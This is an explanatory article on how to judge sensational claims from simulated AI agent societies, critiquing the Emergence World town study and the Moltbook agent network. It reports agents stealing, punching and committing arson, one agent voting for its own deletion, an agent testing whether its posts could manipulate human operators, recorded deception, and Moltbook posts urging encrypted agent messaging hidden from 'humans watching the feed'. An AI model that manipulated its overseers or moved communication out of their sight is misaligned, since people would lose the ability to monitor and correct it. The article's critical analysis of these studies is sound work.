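# How to judge sensational claims from simulated AI agent societies

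## What is a simulated agent society, and what is claimed from one?

A simulated agent society is a computer environment in which several AI agents, each running on a language model, interact over many turns. The environment may be a virtual town, a game, a market or a social network. Some researchers build these societies to study people, using the agents as stand-ins. Others want to know how AI systems behave together. The results mostly reach the public as stories. *How AI agents' societies evolve* (2026), a feature in the magazine Shaastra, describes how agents in a town called Emergence World set fire to a police station and how one agent voted for its own deletion.

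### How a language model becomes an agent

A language model is a program trained on large amounts of text to predict the next token, which is a word or part of one. To generate text, the model computes probabilities for the next token, draws one at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the input and repeats (Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich, 2026, *Inference After Coding Agents*). Because the draw is random, the same input can give different outputs. The model's parameters, the numbers set in training, stay fixed during use, so the model carries nothing over from one conversation to the next.

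A model by itself only produces text. To turn it into an agent, an engineer wraps it in a second program, the harness. The harness first sends the model its standing instructions, called the *system prompt*, usually with a list of the tools it may use. A tool is any operation that the harness can carry out, such as moving a character or posting a message. When the model produces text in a fixed format that names a tool, the harness performs the operation, adds the result to the text so far, and sends the longer text back to the model. *Memorix* (2026), a paper on agent memory, counts one pass through this cycle as a turn.

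An *agent* is a language model run in a loop, with instructions, memory and tools, so that its outputs become actions. In *I think “agent” may finally have a widely enough agreed upon definition*, the software developer Willison (2025) writes more briefly that an agent "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal". In most of these systems, the harness keeps a text record of past events as the agent's memory and pastes some of it into the next prompt.

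*The Energy Society* (Hansen, Tonini and colleagues, 2026) puts five agents into an economy that lasts 30 simulated days. Agents earn energy by answering exam questions ("jobs") and use it for every token they generate. One call to a model uses 0.015 × T × √S units of energy, where T is the number of tokens and S is the model's size, so 1,000 tokens use 30 units for a model of size 4 and 45 for one of size 9. The harness deactivates an agent when its energy reaches zero, and only a donation from another agent can reactivate it.

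One day for agent 1 goes like this:

1. The harness draws twelve jobs, worth 200, 500 or 800 units according to difficulty. It then assembles a prompt from the rules, the agent's objective, a record of its last ten days, and the energy and recent history of the other four.
2. In a first call, the model produces a recommended action for every agent, itself included, with a short reason. The harness collects the recommendations of all five agents and shows them to everyone.
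3. In a second call, the model selects one action: attempt a job, donate energy or stay idle. It has no information about the final choices of the others.
4. If the action was a job, a third call presents the question with its multiple-choice options. The harness checks the answer and splits the reward among all the agents that got that job right.
5. The harness updates the energy accounts and adds the day to each agent's record.

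So each day, this agent makes at most three calls to a language model, with bookkeeping in between. The designers also wrote the list of actions agents could take. In the basic version, no agent could sabotage a rival because the list had no such action. When Hansen and colleagues added one, only one of the five agents used it, four times in all.

### Runs, conditions and chance

A *run* is one complete execution of a simulation. A *condition* is one version of the set-up, such as one with a particular model or wording, and researchers may run it many times. Hansen and colleagues built six variants of their economy, each in a competitive and a cooperative form, and ran each of the twelve conditions five times.

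Experimenters compare conditions to find out what causes a behavior. The competitive and cooperative forms differ mainly in one sentence of the prompt. The competitive prompt includes "Your goal is to maximize your own energy", and the cooperative prompt replaces the agent's own energy with the total energy of all the agents. In the basic economy, agent 1 never donated under the competitive prompt. Under the cooperative prompt, donations made up 29% of its actions, and it sometimes gave away so much that it ran out of energy. A reporter who saw only the cooperative runs could have described this as machine self-sacrifice without realizing that it depended on the prompt.

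To keep such comparisons fair, experimenters use a *random seed*, a number that starts a computer's random-number generator. The same seed always produces the same series of draws. In the Energy Society, the seeds fix which jobs come up, so the jobs were the same in every condition. The seeds don't fix the language models' outputs, so two runs with the same seed can still differ greatly.

*MANGO Arena* (Amar, 2026) simulates a supply chain of four companies, each run by an agent. Amar divided the variance of each company's orders by the variance of customer demand, and ran the same games twice with identical prompts, seeds and settings. In one game, played by GPT-6 Luna, the ratio for the company at the top of the chain was 8.0 in the first run and 134.2 in the second. No call to the model failed in either run, so the remaining explanation is randomness in the model's sampling. The chain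 amplifies small differences because each company's orders are the next company's demand. Most agent societies have similar feedback, since one agent's output is another's input, so a different remark early in a run can change the outcome.

A language model can give different answers to the same request even with its randomness turned off. Most models have a setting called temperature, and at zero the model always takes the most probable token. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, from the AI company Thinking Machines, describes sending one model the same request about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature zero and getting 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens, then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". The answers differed because computers round as they add, so the order of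 the additions can slightly change the sum, and a busy server adds in a different order from a quiet one. With modified, slower software, all 1,000 answers were identical. This helps anyone who wants to reproduce a run exactly, but a single run can't show whether its outcome was typical, even if it is reproducible.

### From rules to language models

Simulated societies are much older than language models. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agent-Based Modeling in the Philosophy of Science* (2023) traces the method to work on segregation and cooperation in the 1970s and 1980s. In the economist Thomas Schelling's segregation model, two kinds of agents live on a grid, and an agent moves when too small a share of its neighbours are its own kind. Even a mild preference for similar neighbours can produce sharply divided districts, although no agent's rule requires them.

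Later models, such as Joshua Epstein and Robert Axtell's Sugarscape of 1996, added more to the agents' world, but the agents still followed explicit rules. These rules were the attraction, because anyone can read Schelling's rule, change the threshold and see what happens to the districts.

From 2023 on, researchers began to replace the rule with a language model. Smallville, built at Stanford, had 25 agents in a small town, and Project Sid placed agents in the video game Minecraft. *From the Fluency Fallacy to the Micro-to-Macro Validity Gap* (Taillandier, Zucker and colleagues, 2026) lists a platform with more than 10,000 agents. These agents can gossip, plan and plead, which Schelling's could not. *Too Human to Model* (2025) argues that this makes their behaviour too detailed to work as an abstraction and too artificial to work as an explanation. The rule is now a very large set of parameters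 plus whatever text the harness supplies, and nobody can understand it just by reading it.

Most of these projects are closed simulations, in which researchers set the starting state, control the inputs, and can rerun the simulation with one thing changed. Others run on live platforms, where a person may have prompted an action in the log and no one can rerun events to see whether it would happen again. In AI Village, a project of the non-profit AI Digest, 15 agents with their own computers act on the real world. According to Shaastra's account, it is not a controlled experiment. On Moltbook, a social network for agents, each agent has a human owner who can tell it what to do. Live platforms have the advantage of more closely resembling the conditions in which people use agents.

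### Four claims in one headline

Suppose a headline reads "AI agents left alone in virtual village invent a tax, then jail a neighbour who won't pay," and the story is based on one week-long run with eight agents, all using the same model. A reader could draw any of four conclusions.

1. **Occurrence:** this happened once, in this set-up.
2. **Tendency:** this model tends to do it.
3. **Deployment:** AI systems in real use will do it.
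4. **Human society:** human societies work this way.

The evidence for the *occurrence* claim is the log, the system prompts and the list of tools. The log should contain the proposal, the refusal and the action that locked the neighbour up. If the designers supplied a jail and a tool named "imprison", the word "invent" is hard to justify. Someone also has to check that the model produced the action. In Amar's first round of games, 22 of 288 calls to one model failed, and the software recorded each failure as both a decision to order nothing and a broken rule. The nouns need checking too, because a "tax" might be a shared pot of coins and a "jail" might be a closed door.

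The claim that something happened in a simulation is modest but still useful, because one genuine case refutes anyone who said it could not happen. Modellers call this a proof of possibility, and it requires no comparison with the outside world.

Supporting the *tendency* claim requires counting how often the event occurs across repeated runs. If there was only one run and the event occurred in it, the 95% confidence interval for the event's frequency is 2.5% to 100%, even assuming nobody picked the run for its story. If a jailing occurred in 27 of 30 runs, the interval would narrow to roughly 73% to 98%. Thirty runs is a realistic number. *Towards Operational Validation of LLM-Agent Social Simulations* (2025) reports 30 runs of a simulated technology forum with identical parameters and different seeds, done because earlier studies had so often relied on a single run. In *AI Agents Alone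 Are Not (Yet) Sufficient for Social Simulation*, Li and Tao (2026) similarly criticize the literature for relying on a few selected transcripts.

Repeating a simulation would not be enough to show what caused the result, since 30 runs of one system prompt could all reflect a quirk of that prompt. Researchers would also have to rerun the village with reworded instructions, and with other companies' models in the same setting. If every model ends up jailing the neighbour, the village's design is a more likely cause than the model. Hansen and colleagues, who ran each condition five times, describe their results only as evidence of "possible dynamics", which seems about right.

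A claim about *deployment* extends beyond the simulated village. An agent in an office has different instructions, tools and permissions, and people may be watching it. Someone must first define the office equivalent of jailing, perhaps several agents agreeing to cut another one off from a shared budget. The evidence would then be records of real use, or tests in a faithful copy of a real workplace, with the version of the model that people actually use. The version matters because a finding about one model may not hold for its successor. Gunsilius and colleagues repeated an experiment in which agents analysed data on immigration after their prompts had assigned them a view for or against it. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, 59% of the analyses that passed review gave a statistically significant result in the direction of the assigned view. With the newer Claude Sonnet 5.5, none did.

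The *human society* claim does not depend on the deployment claim, and it needs data about people. The villagers' tax may show how a tax could arise, but whether real taxes arose that way is a separate question. Philosophers of science distinguish the two as "how-possibly" and "how-actually" explanations. The model may have produced a tax because it learned from text full of taxes and jails, whereas a human village may have adopted one because it had a bridge to repair. *Mechanism Plausibility in Generative Agent-Based Modeling* (2026) contains the general form of this objection: researchers mostly show that a simulation can produce some phenomenon, then treat that success as a licence to explore unknown scenarios, for which they would need the right mechanism.

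A better test would put groups of people through the same game and compare the results. Even then, a good match might hold only for the group as a whole. *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents* (2026), which compares agents with humans in social dilemmas, shows that agents may reproduce a group's overall behaviour while being poor stand-ins for its members. Such agents might be adequate for describing a trend, but they are a weak basis for predicting what people would do if the tax doubled, because that depends on how individuals respond. Taillandier and colleagues grade the uses of these simulations by the evidence each requires. They accept games and, under certain conditions, the search for hypotheses. For causal explanation, they want the language model confined inside a conventional rule-based simulation, and they consider precise forecasts, such as election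 results, unsupported by current methods. Companies are nevertheless selling predictions of how the public will react, and their funding is in the hundreds of millions of dollars, according to Shaastra's report.

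## What did the virtual town of arsonists show?

Emergence World is a simulated town where AI agents set fire to a police station. Emergence AI, a New York company that builds AI agents for businesses, ran the simulation in the spring of 2026 and published its results in May. The company's press list, CoverageBook's *Emergence coverage*, has 47 pieces on the study, including a Guardian article of 14 May headlined "Digital arson spree by 'AI Bonnie and Clyde' raises fears over autonomous tech". Most of what a reader needs to judge that headline is in the appendices of the company's paper, which include the instructions the researchers gave the agents.

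### Five copies of one town

*Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026) describes five copies of the same town, each with ten agents and a planned run of 15 days. In four, a single model ran all ten agents: Claude Sonnet 4.6 from Anthropic, Grok 4.1 Fast from xAI, Gemini 3 Flash from Google or GPT-5-mini from OpenAI. In the fifth, three agents ran on Gemini, three on Grok, two on Claude and two on GPT-5-mini. The ten characters had the same names and jobs in every town, which has caused some confusion because there were five Miras and five Floras.

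The town had more than 40 locations, New York's weather and local time, a news feed and internet access. Agents acted through more than 120 tools, some of which worked only in one place, such as voting at the town hall. Agents constantly lost energy and died if they ran out. Recharging cost ComputeCredits, the town's currency. Every agent started with three credits and could get more by presenting its achievements at a regular grant round, asking another agent or stealing. The agents could also pass laws or expel an agent if 70% voted in favour.

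A "crime" in the paper is a successful use of one of three tools, which punch another agent, steal its credits or set fire to a building. The company gave the totals in a blog post, Emergence AI's *Emergence World*, and the paper adds the number of survivors:

| World | Crimes | Agents alive at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 683 | 10 |
| Mixed | 352 | 3 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 183 | 0 (all dead in about four days) |
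| GPT-5-mini | 2 | 0 (all dead within seven days) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0 | 10 |

The table doesn't support the idea that crime led to extinction. The Fortune headline over Angelo's *Researchers let AI models run a simulated society. Claude was the safest* (2026) implied that it did in the Grok world by mentioning the two together. But the Gemini agents committed the most crimes and all survived, while the GPT-5-mini agents committed two and all died. The Grok world, while it lasted, also had about the same crime rate as the Gemini world, with 183 crimes in four days and 683 in fifteen both coming to about 46 a day.

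The games site Kotaku went further in *Researchers Put Grok AI in Charge of a World Simulation*, which used the terms "murder" and "total extinction of all living beings". Agents could die only by running out of energy or by a vote, so no agent could murder another. The "living beings" were ten software agents.

### Mira, Flora and the vote

The Guardian's "Bonnie and Clyde" were two Gemini agents called Mira and Flora. According to Malwarebytes' retelling in *Researchers left AI agents alone in a virtual town* (2026), they declared themselves romantic partners, grew despondent about the town's government, and burned the town hall, the pier and an office tower. Mira then voted for its own deletion. According to the company's blog, Mira wrote in its diary that the vote was "the only remaining act of agency that preserves coherence". Tech Monitor quotes the company as calling this the first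 recorded case of an AI agent choosing to end itself.

Malwarebytes lists the self-deletion among the incidents in the Gemini world, but that can't be right. All ten agents in that world were alive on the last day, and Akkil and colleagues found no case in any world of agents creating a new member, so nobody could have replaced Mira. Tech Monitor places the vote in the mixed world. That fits the paper, which reports that Gemini ran both Mira and Flora in the mixed world and that seven of the ten agents there died. The most famous criminals therefore weren't in the town with the most crimes.

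Nearly every element of the story was an option in the software. Agents had a tool for labelling one another, and "romantic partner" was one of its 20 labels. A fire closed a building for four hours, after which it could burn again. The town's government allowed agents to remove one another by vote, and a hidden administrator agent carried out the result. The blog describes Mira's vote as decisive, so other agents must have voted for the removal too, and Mira's exit was as much an expulsion as a resignation. The designers did not supply Mira's decision to vote against itself or the reason in the diary, and both are odd and worth recording as something that one agent did once.

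The company also reports that Mira began testing whether its billboard posts could manipulate the human operators, and describes this as an awareness that nobody had explicitly programmed. But Mira's assigned job was to run social experiments "to understand and influence agent behavior", set up trust tests and publish the findings. Every agent also received a general prompt that mentioned secrets to uncover "in Emergence World and beyond". Mira extended its experiments from agents to people on its own, but this was a small departure from its instructions.

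### What the designers told the agents

The harness built a new system prompt for each agent at the start of every turn, and Akkil and colleagues print the template. It gives a percentage for each of four needs: knowledge, self-care, energy and influence. An agent could refill its influence by getting a proposal accepted, writing a good blog post or posting on the town billboard. It could also "assert social dominance through physical interactions (punch, intimidate, kiss, flirt, hug)". The designers offered this reward for punching even though they warned in the next sentence that physical violence is criminal.

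The paper prints this passage twice. The second version, in a section that documents the prohibitions, omits the list in brackets, although the researchers call the extract verbatim. Anyone who read only that section would not learn that the prompt listed punching as a way to gain influence.

Agents had a stronger incentive to steal, because credits bought energy and an agent without energy died. The prompt presented stealing as an option but described it as illegal, risky and not recommended. Each agent started with three credits, and one theft took everything the victim had, up to ten. The software then made the thief run home, where agents also recharged. But the tool's description included a warning that the victim and any bystanders would know who did it.

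The description of arson calls it an extreme criminal act, then adds "use it only if your character is driven to destruction, revenge, or chaos". A person would probably take this as a deterrent, but a language model playing a character may also take it as guidance on when burning a building would be in character.

The designers also gave each agent a job, and the job titles are milder than the instructions behind them. Anchor, the town's "conflict mediator", "sparks honest debate", according to the project's GitHub page, Emergence AI's *Emergence World*. Anchor's prompt begins "You manufacture productive conflict. Complacency is the enemy" and recommends "physical confrontations" among its methods. Flora, the "resource strategist", was to use its wealth to "build loyalty or destabilize rivals". Blackbox, the "intel specialist", was to take what it could and trade, expose or weaponize what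 it learned. Kade, the "risk researcher", was to take the risks that others avoided. Only Lovely, the "community anchor", had a job that was partly about restraint. It was to ask whether the town should do something as well as whether it could.

Several instructions applied to every agent. Under the heading "BIAS TOWARD ACTION", the designers warned that agents who only talked or watched would lose energy and influence faster. They told the agents, in capitals, to use physical interactions, and named hugging, kissing and flirting. Under the town's constitution, "only state-changes in the world environment constitute Action". Setting a fire meets that definition, as does constructing a building, but talking doesn't.

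The opening of the Grok world's log follows these job descriptions closely. Blackbox punched Anchor, and Anchor punched back in the same minute with the words "punch the complacency out!" About an hour later Flora, whose job was to penalize inaction, threatened Anchor over "stagnant pitches" and then stole its credits. The first punch came within hours of the start, and five agents had committed violations by the end of the first day. Live Science's *AI agents resorted to crime and self-destruction to survive* reports the researchers' explanation that the models had ample time to evolve distinct personalities, which seems hard to reconcile with such early crimes.

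The prompt told each agent which model its "brain" ran on. This line therefore varied between the worlds along with the model, though Akkil and colleagues describe the model as the only difference. In *Emergence World* on Substack, aigovernancelead called the outcomes "remarkably on-brand for each model family". One possible reason is that the models' training data describes their reputations, so a model told it is Grok behaves as people expect Grok to behave. I would not put much weight on this explanation without a test. Running the town again with the line removed or the names swapped would be an easy one.

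### The rules in the press and the rules in the appendix

The news coverage did not make any of this clear. Malwarebytes wrote that the agents "were told not to commit crimes", though it added that the researchers had supplied the tools for committing them. *AI agents turned to theft, intimidation and collapse in simulated worlds* (Desmarais, 2026), published by Euronews, listed theft, arson, violence, deception and hoarding as prohibited. Angelo listed theft, property destruction and deception. None of the three mentioned that the prompt had offered influence in return for punching.

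The journalists were repeating what the company had told them, since the blog lists the same five prohibitions. They may not have had the prompts. In June, Emergence AI was still promising a full research publication on the project's GitHub page, although the paper is dated May 2026.

The paper repeats the list of five, and Akkil and colleagues write that the agents received the rules through the constitution, the system prompt and the tool descriptions. The texts in the appendix cover only three of the five. The prompt calls violence criminal and theft illegal, and the tool descriptions do the same for punching, stealing and arson. The constitution's five original articles ban none of these acts. Nothing in the appendix forbids deception or hoarding, and the researchers elsewhere class deception among acts that "break no explicitly prohibited rule". Mira was instructed to "spread strategic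 information", which comes close to an instruction to deceive.

The story then entered the OECD's monitor of AI incident news as *AI Agents Commit Virtual Arson and Self-Deletion in Long-Term Simulation*. The entry classifies the simulation as an "AI Incident", the category for harm that has already occurred, on the grounds that the agents harmed "virtual communities and property". The page labels this reasoning as AI-generated and says it should not be treated as the OECD's official view. At least one incident in the database therefore consists of fires in a simulated town, which its owners had equipped with an arson tool, and this affects what a count of those incidents means.

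### Counts that do not agree

The blog reports 352 crimes in the mixed world, while the paper's table of crimes by agent totals 237. The researchers do not explain the difference. It may come from intimidation, which the project's GitHub page includes in its measure of public order but the paper leaves out of its definition of crime. But the table seems to include some intimidation too. It lists three violations for Kade, which the paper describes elsewhere as two thefts and one act of intimidation, so the total should be two according to the table's caption.

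The paper's table lists 28 fires for Flora, but its narrative of the same run gives 56. Both figures can't be right, since the table has only 55 fires for all ten agents together. Someone may have counted each fire twice, as 56 is twice 28, but other details favour the larger number. On day 10, Kade complained to Flora of 27 burned buildings, and the narrative has Flora burning 12 more on day 12, which makes 39 by then if Kade counted correctly.

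The voting figures also differ between the blog and the paper. Akkil and colleagues treat an approval rate between 55% and 85% as healthy, a lower rate as gridlock and a higher one as rubber-stamping. In the blog, the mixed, Gemini and Grok worlds all fall within the healthy range, but in the paper only the Gemini world clearly does. There, the researchers put the mixed world near the boundary with gridlock and describe the Grok world as passing a few proposals "at high approval". Angelo's article gives the blog's version and says Gemini and Grok showed more "deliberative balance" than Claude.

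The voting procedure may partly explain the Claude world's 98% approval rate, which the company reads as a sign of conformity. The proposer's support counted automatically, and a proposal passed as soon as six other agents voted for it. The Claude agents cast 332 votes on 58 proposals, an average of just under six per proposal. If voting usually stopped at the sixth vote in favour, up to three agents per proposal had no chance to object.

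Some of these discrepancies are small, and none changes the order of the worlds, but they affect the company's explanations of its results. Crime in the mixed world rose quickly and then levelled off, which Akkil and colleagues suggest may reflect saturation or "internal restraint". The blog dates the levelling-off to the time when seven of the ten agents died, leaving only three who could commit crimes. The researchers also describe the same ten agents in two incompatible ways. They credit a "low-violation majority" when explaining why Grok agents behaved better in the mixed world than among themselves, but call the majority "high-violation" when praising the Claude agents for doing research in difficult surroundings. Their table shows that Mira and Flora committed 216 of the 237 violations, so the first description is accurate.

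### Did Claude agents turn to crime?

The blog's most consequential claim is that Claude agents, which were peaceful among themselves, "adopted coercive tactics like intimidation and theft" when they were mixed with agents running on other models. The company calls this normative drift and concludes that safety is a property of the whole population of agents as well as of each model. Tech Monitor, Desmarais and Malwarebytes all reported the claim.

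The two Claude agents in the mixed world, Kade and Lovely, took 8,168 actions between them and committed three violations. Kade committed all three, so the evidence comes from one agent. All three were against Flora, after Flora had burned Kade's home twice and the library twice. On day 10, Kade sent Flora a threatening message listing the fires, then stole from Flora twice.

Akkil and colleagues compare this with the Kade of the Claude-only world, which committed no violations in 1,826 actions. The mixed-world Kade committed three in 4,122. An agent offending at that rate would average 1.3 violations in 1,826 actions and would commit none about a quarter of the time. This calculation treats the three violations as independent, but they all belonged to one quarrel, so it understates the chance of seeing none.

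The Claude-only world also had no fires, so no agent there lost its home to arson the way Kade did. Kade may have absorbed its neighbours' norms, as the company believes, or Claude agents may always have been disposed to retaliate against an arsonist, which would involve no drift. To separate these explanations, the researchers could place an arsonist in a town of Claude agents and see whether those agents retaliate, and whether they also begin to steal from neighbours who have done nothing to them, which Kade did not do.

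The mixed world is also a poor place to compare models, because the researchers gave each model different jobs. Claude ran Kade and Lovely, who was the town's conscience. Gemini ran Anchor, Flora and Mira, whose jobs were to manufacture conflict, destabilize rivals and manipulate the others. Akkil and colleagues argue that violations depend on the model and not the job, and one good comparison supports them. Kade's violation rate was 0.07% on Claude in the mixed world and 3.6% on Grok in the Grok-only world. Yet in the mixed world, violations made up 7.8% of Flora's actions, 3.1% of Mira's and 0.6% of Anchor's, a thirteenfold range with the same model in the same town. The job, or what happened to each agent along the way, evidently mattered too.

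### What the researchers concede, and what the company sells

Akkil and colleagues are more open about the limits of their study than most of the coverage was. They report one "representative" run for each world, make no statistical claims about which model is better, and ask readers to treat their observations as illustrations rather than causal claims. The blog contains a similar disclaimer. They also say they chose "Fast", "Flash" and "mini" models to save money, so the makers' best models might behave differently. Those labels cover only three of the four models. The fourth, Claude Sonnet 4.6, was Anthropic's mid-range model, with a cheaper one below it. The Grok model was a version without reasoning. Claude may therefore have appeared safest partly because the models were unevenly matched.

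The researchers don't always keep to the paper's caveats. When they define their measure of crime, they make a causal claim about models by writing that a high count under identical rules points to the model rather than the environment as the source of the coercion.

The researchers respond to the objection about single runs by saying that they ran each configuration several times, and that the numbers changed but the "qualitative macro-behavior" stayed the same. If so, this is important, because the five results would be closer to tendencies than to anecdotes. But they do not report the number of runs or any results from the others. The behaviour that stayed the same is also loosely defined. The researchers assigned each world a label by hand, such as "collapse" or "dysfunction without governance". They gave the second label, which requires an intact population, to the GPT-5-mini world even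 though everybody in it died.

A later study by the company can't show whether the first town's 683 crimes would occur again, because it was a new experiment with a new design. The company announced the study, Emergence World 2, in September 2026. Wallstreetcn's *研究显示AI智能体在模拟实验中撒谎、偷窃，投票“杀死”同类*, a Chinese report based on Bloomberg's coverage, says the study had seven worlds, lasted 16 days and included staged shocks such as phishing attacks and false information. In one scenario, agents accepted a false report without checking it and voted to "kill" another agent.

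Emergence AI also has a commercial interest in the conclusion. Its blog post ends with a call for "formally verified safety architectures", meaning software mathematically proven to obey certain rules. Satya Nitta, then the chief executive, told Tech Monitor that no amount of safeguards inside the models would keep such systems predictable, and proposed a "neuroformal" approach that combines language models with formal methods. By the end of September, according to its press list, the company was marketing neuroformal AI to chip designers. This interest doesn't make the results false, but the experiment did not test the proposed remedy. None of the five worlds had a formally verified safety layer, including the one town without crime, which differed from the others in its model.

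The company deserves credit for printing the prompts in an appendix, since every criticism above of what the agents were told depends on it. The researchers also state openly there that the three criminal tools "exist to create genuine moral dilemmas". The status of the logs is less clear, because the researchers announce their release in the paper, including the tool calls behind its tables, but in June the GitHub page still listed the tool-call data as "coming soon". With the full logs, an outsider could settle the question of Flora's fires in a few minutes.

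### What survives

Agents in these towns did punch, steal and burn hundreds of times, although the prompt or the tool's description labelled each act a crime. The exact totals are uncertain, but no plausible correction would bring the Gemini world's count of 683 close to zero. A written prohibition therefore doesn't reliably stop these models from using a tool. Akkil and colleagues conclude that a rule in a prompt can fail, whereas software that blocks an action can't be persuaded to allow it. Leaving out the arson tool would have been enough to prevent arson.

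The most interesting result is the difference between the models, which the prompts don't explain. Every world had the same jobs and the same reward for punching, so these could explain why there was crime at all, but not why the Claude agents committed none. In the Claude world, Flora, who had the same orders to make inaction expensive, proposed a tax on inaction, and Anchor, who was told to manufacture conflict, proposed that all public research claims be testable. In the Grok world, the same two characters were fighting within hours. If the unreported runs did look similar, Claude Sonnet 4.6 is probably much less likely than Gemini 3 Flash or Grok 4.1 Fast to use violent tools under this particular prompt. That would not be enough to call it the "safest" model, partly because the Claude world also had the most confirmed cases of deception.

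Normative drift is a reasonable but untested hypothesis, and important if true, because companies increasingly put agents from different makers to work together. So far, the only evidence for it is Kade's three acts against a neighbour who had burned down its house, in one run of a town where each model had different jobs. Testing it would take many runs of the mixed world, with the jobs rotated among the models.

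## Did the agents do it, or did people?

Emergence AI ran every agent in its towns itself, so there is little doubt that language models chose to light the fires. On a live platform, thousands of strangers run the agents, and a post in an agent's name may come from the agent, its owner or an intruder. Moltbook, a social network for agents that opened in late January 2026, shows how hard it is to tell afterwards which of them wrote a post.

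Moltbook resembles the discussion site Reddit, with posts, comments, votes and topic communities. *Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2026), a study from the University of Passau, describes how an agent joins. The owner installs OpenClaw, an open-source harness, on their computer and adds Moltbook's instruction file to it. The owner then confirms the agent by email and with a post on X. A scheduler called the *heartbeat* then activates the agent at set intervals. Each time, the agent downloads a checklist from Moltbook's server and works through it, reading the feed and perhaps commenting or posting.

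Within days, agents were discussing their own consciousness and had founded a lobster-themed religion called Crustafarianism. An agent named "evil" posted a call for the "total deletion" of human influence, which *Agents in the Wild* (Zhang, Mei and colleagues, 2026) counts among the site's anti-human rhetoric. Elon Musk wrote of "the very early stages of the singularity".

### What reporters and security researchers found

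Within minutes of looking at Moltbook's code, the security company Wiz found a key that opened the whole database. Wiz's *Hacking Moltbook* reports that 1.5 million registered agents belonged to about 17,000 human owners, or 88 agents each on average. Anyone could register millions more with a simple loop. Moltbook did not check whether an "agent" was an AI, so a person could post as one with a single web request. Outsiders could also take over any account and edit any post, and Wiz's researchers changed a post to prove it. Moltbook closed these holes by 1 February, but nobody can now be sure that a post from the first few days is unaltered.

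Wiz concluded that the network was "largely humans operating fleets of bots", which is a stronger claim than the ratio supports. Most registered agents were idle, and only 55,932 accounts had posted anything by 10 February. The ratio also can't show who wrote the active agents' posts. By contrast, Zerhoudi and colleagues ruled out bot farms because all but eight of the 106,916 X accounts linked to agents had exactly one agent. But one person can open many X accounts, and 71% of the linked accounts had a default picture and no biography. Zhang and colleagues found signs of coordination in 13.7% of agents, including 141 with numbered variants of the same name.

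People could easily take part in Moltbook. A Wired reporter posed as a bot with ChatGPT's help, according to Engadget's *What the hell is Moltbook, the social network for AI agents?*. The Daily Dot describes an X user who posted screenshots of directing a bot to announce a plan to "overthrow humanity". Some famous posts may never have appeared on the site. Platformer's *Five ways of thinking about Moltbook* reports that many of the most popular posts about Moltbook on X were fake, including one in which an agent appeared to publish its owner's credit card details.

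These cases prove that people could fake agent posts and that some did, but they don't show how often it happened. In The Verge's *Humans are infiltrating the social network for AI bots*, Jameson O'Reilly, a security researcher who had found the same hole in the database, called the share of posts written by people "close to impossible to measure".

Some commentators then overcorrected and exaggerated the human role. Business Today (2026) reported that MIT Technology Review had found that humans wrote the most dramatic posts. Schneier on Security's *On Moltbook* (2026) quotes a weaker claim from the magazine, that "many people have pointed out" that a lot of the viral comments came from people posing as bots. It also quotes industry executive Cobus Greyling's claim that "nothing happens without explicit human direction", which can't be literally true of a system whose scheduler lets an agent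 post while its owner is asleep. Some researchers made the opposite mistake. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026) states as fact that on Moltbook "there are no human users in the interaction loop", which nobody outside the platform could have known.

### Tracing one campaign to its owner

Some of the most alarming posts were about how agents could talk in private. Harlan Stewart, who works in communications at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, looked up the people behind them. He told The Verge that two of the high-profile posts came from agents whose owners were marketing AI messaging apps.

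The best-documented case is eudaemon_0, one of the site's most prominent agents, which campaigned for encrypted messaging between agents, safe from "humans watching the feed". *The Rise of AI Agent Communities* (2026) ranks it second on the site as a link between other accounts and reprints its public profile, which offers to help agents "connect securely with each other through ClaudeConnect". The blogger Scott Alexander reported in Astral Codex Ten's *Moltbook* (2026) that the agent's own human user had created ClaudeConnect.

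The posts that looked like agents plotting to escape human oversight also advertised the owner's product. Alexander reads this as "excessive AI loyalty, maybe with a side of direct human puppeteering". The owner may have typed the posts, asked the agent for them, or merely described the app in the agent's instructions and left the agent to act on its own. The public record doesn't show which of these happened.

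### Reading the clock

Ning Li, of Tsinghua University in Beijing, looked for evidence in the times of the posts. An agent left alone should post to the rhythm of its heartbeat, every four hours or more in Moltbook's original instructions. An owner who tells it to post something now breaks the rhythm. Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, turned this idea into a measurement:

1. Take every agent with at least five posts and list the times of its posts. Leave out comments, because agents can also reply when someone mentions them.
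2. Compute the gaps between successive posts, dropping any below one second as duplicates.
3. Divide the standard deviation of the gaps by their mean. The result is the *coefficient of variation*, which measures how uneven the gaps are whatever their average length.
4. Class an agent as autonomous if the coefficient is below 0.5, human-influenced if it is above 1, and mixed in between.

Suppose two agents each make six posts in 20 hours.

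| Agent | Gaps (hours) | Mean | Standard deviation | Coefficient | Class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4, 5, 3, 4, 4 | 4 | 0.63 | 0.16 | Autonomous |
| B | 1, 1, 1, 1, 16 | 4 | 6 | 1.5 | Human-influenced |

Agent A seems to run automatically every four hours. Someone seems to have used Agent B for an evening, gone to bed and come back to it the next day.

Li collected 226,938 posts and 447,043 comments by 55,932 agents, from the launch to 10 February. Only 9,838 of the agents had posted often enough to classify. Of these, 15.3% were classified as autonomous, 29.9% as mixed and 54.8% as human-influenced. The last figure is easy to misquote because it is a share of the classified agents only. The human-influenced group is under 10% of all the agents, and 82% have no classification. The figure also depends on the period covered and the number of posts required. An earlier round of the analysis,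 whose figures remain in the paper, covered fewer days, required only three posts, and found 36.8% human-influenced and 26.5% autonomous.

### Where the clock misleads

At each heartbeat, an agent reads the feed and decides whether to post. If it posts with probability *p* each time, independently of its earlier choices, the coefficient over a long record is √(1 − *p*). An agent that posts at a random half of its heartbeats therefore scores about 0.71, which is classed as "mixed" even though no person has intervened. To be classed as autonomous, it would have to post at more than three-quarters of its heartbeats.

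The heartbeat interval also changed during the study. Zerhoudi and colleagues compared archived copies of Moltbook's instruction files and found that it went from four hours to 30 minutes on 5 February. An agent that followed the instructions exactly, with four gaps of four hours and then twelve of half an hour, would score 1.1 and be classified as human-influenced.

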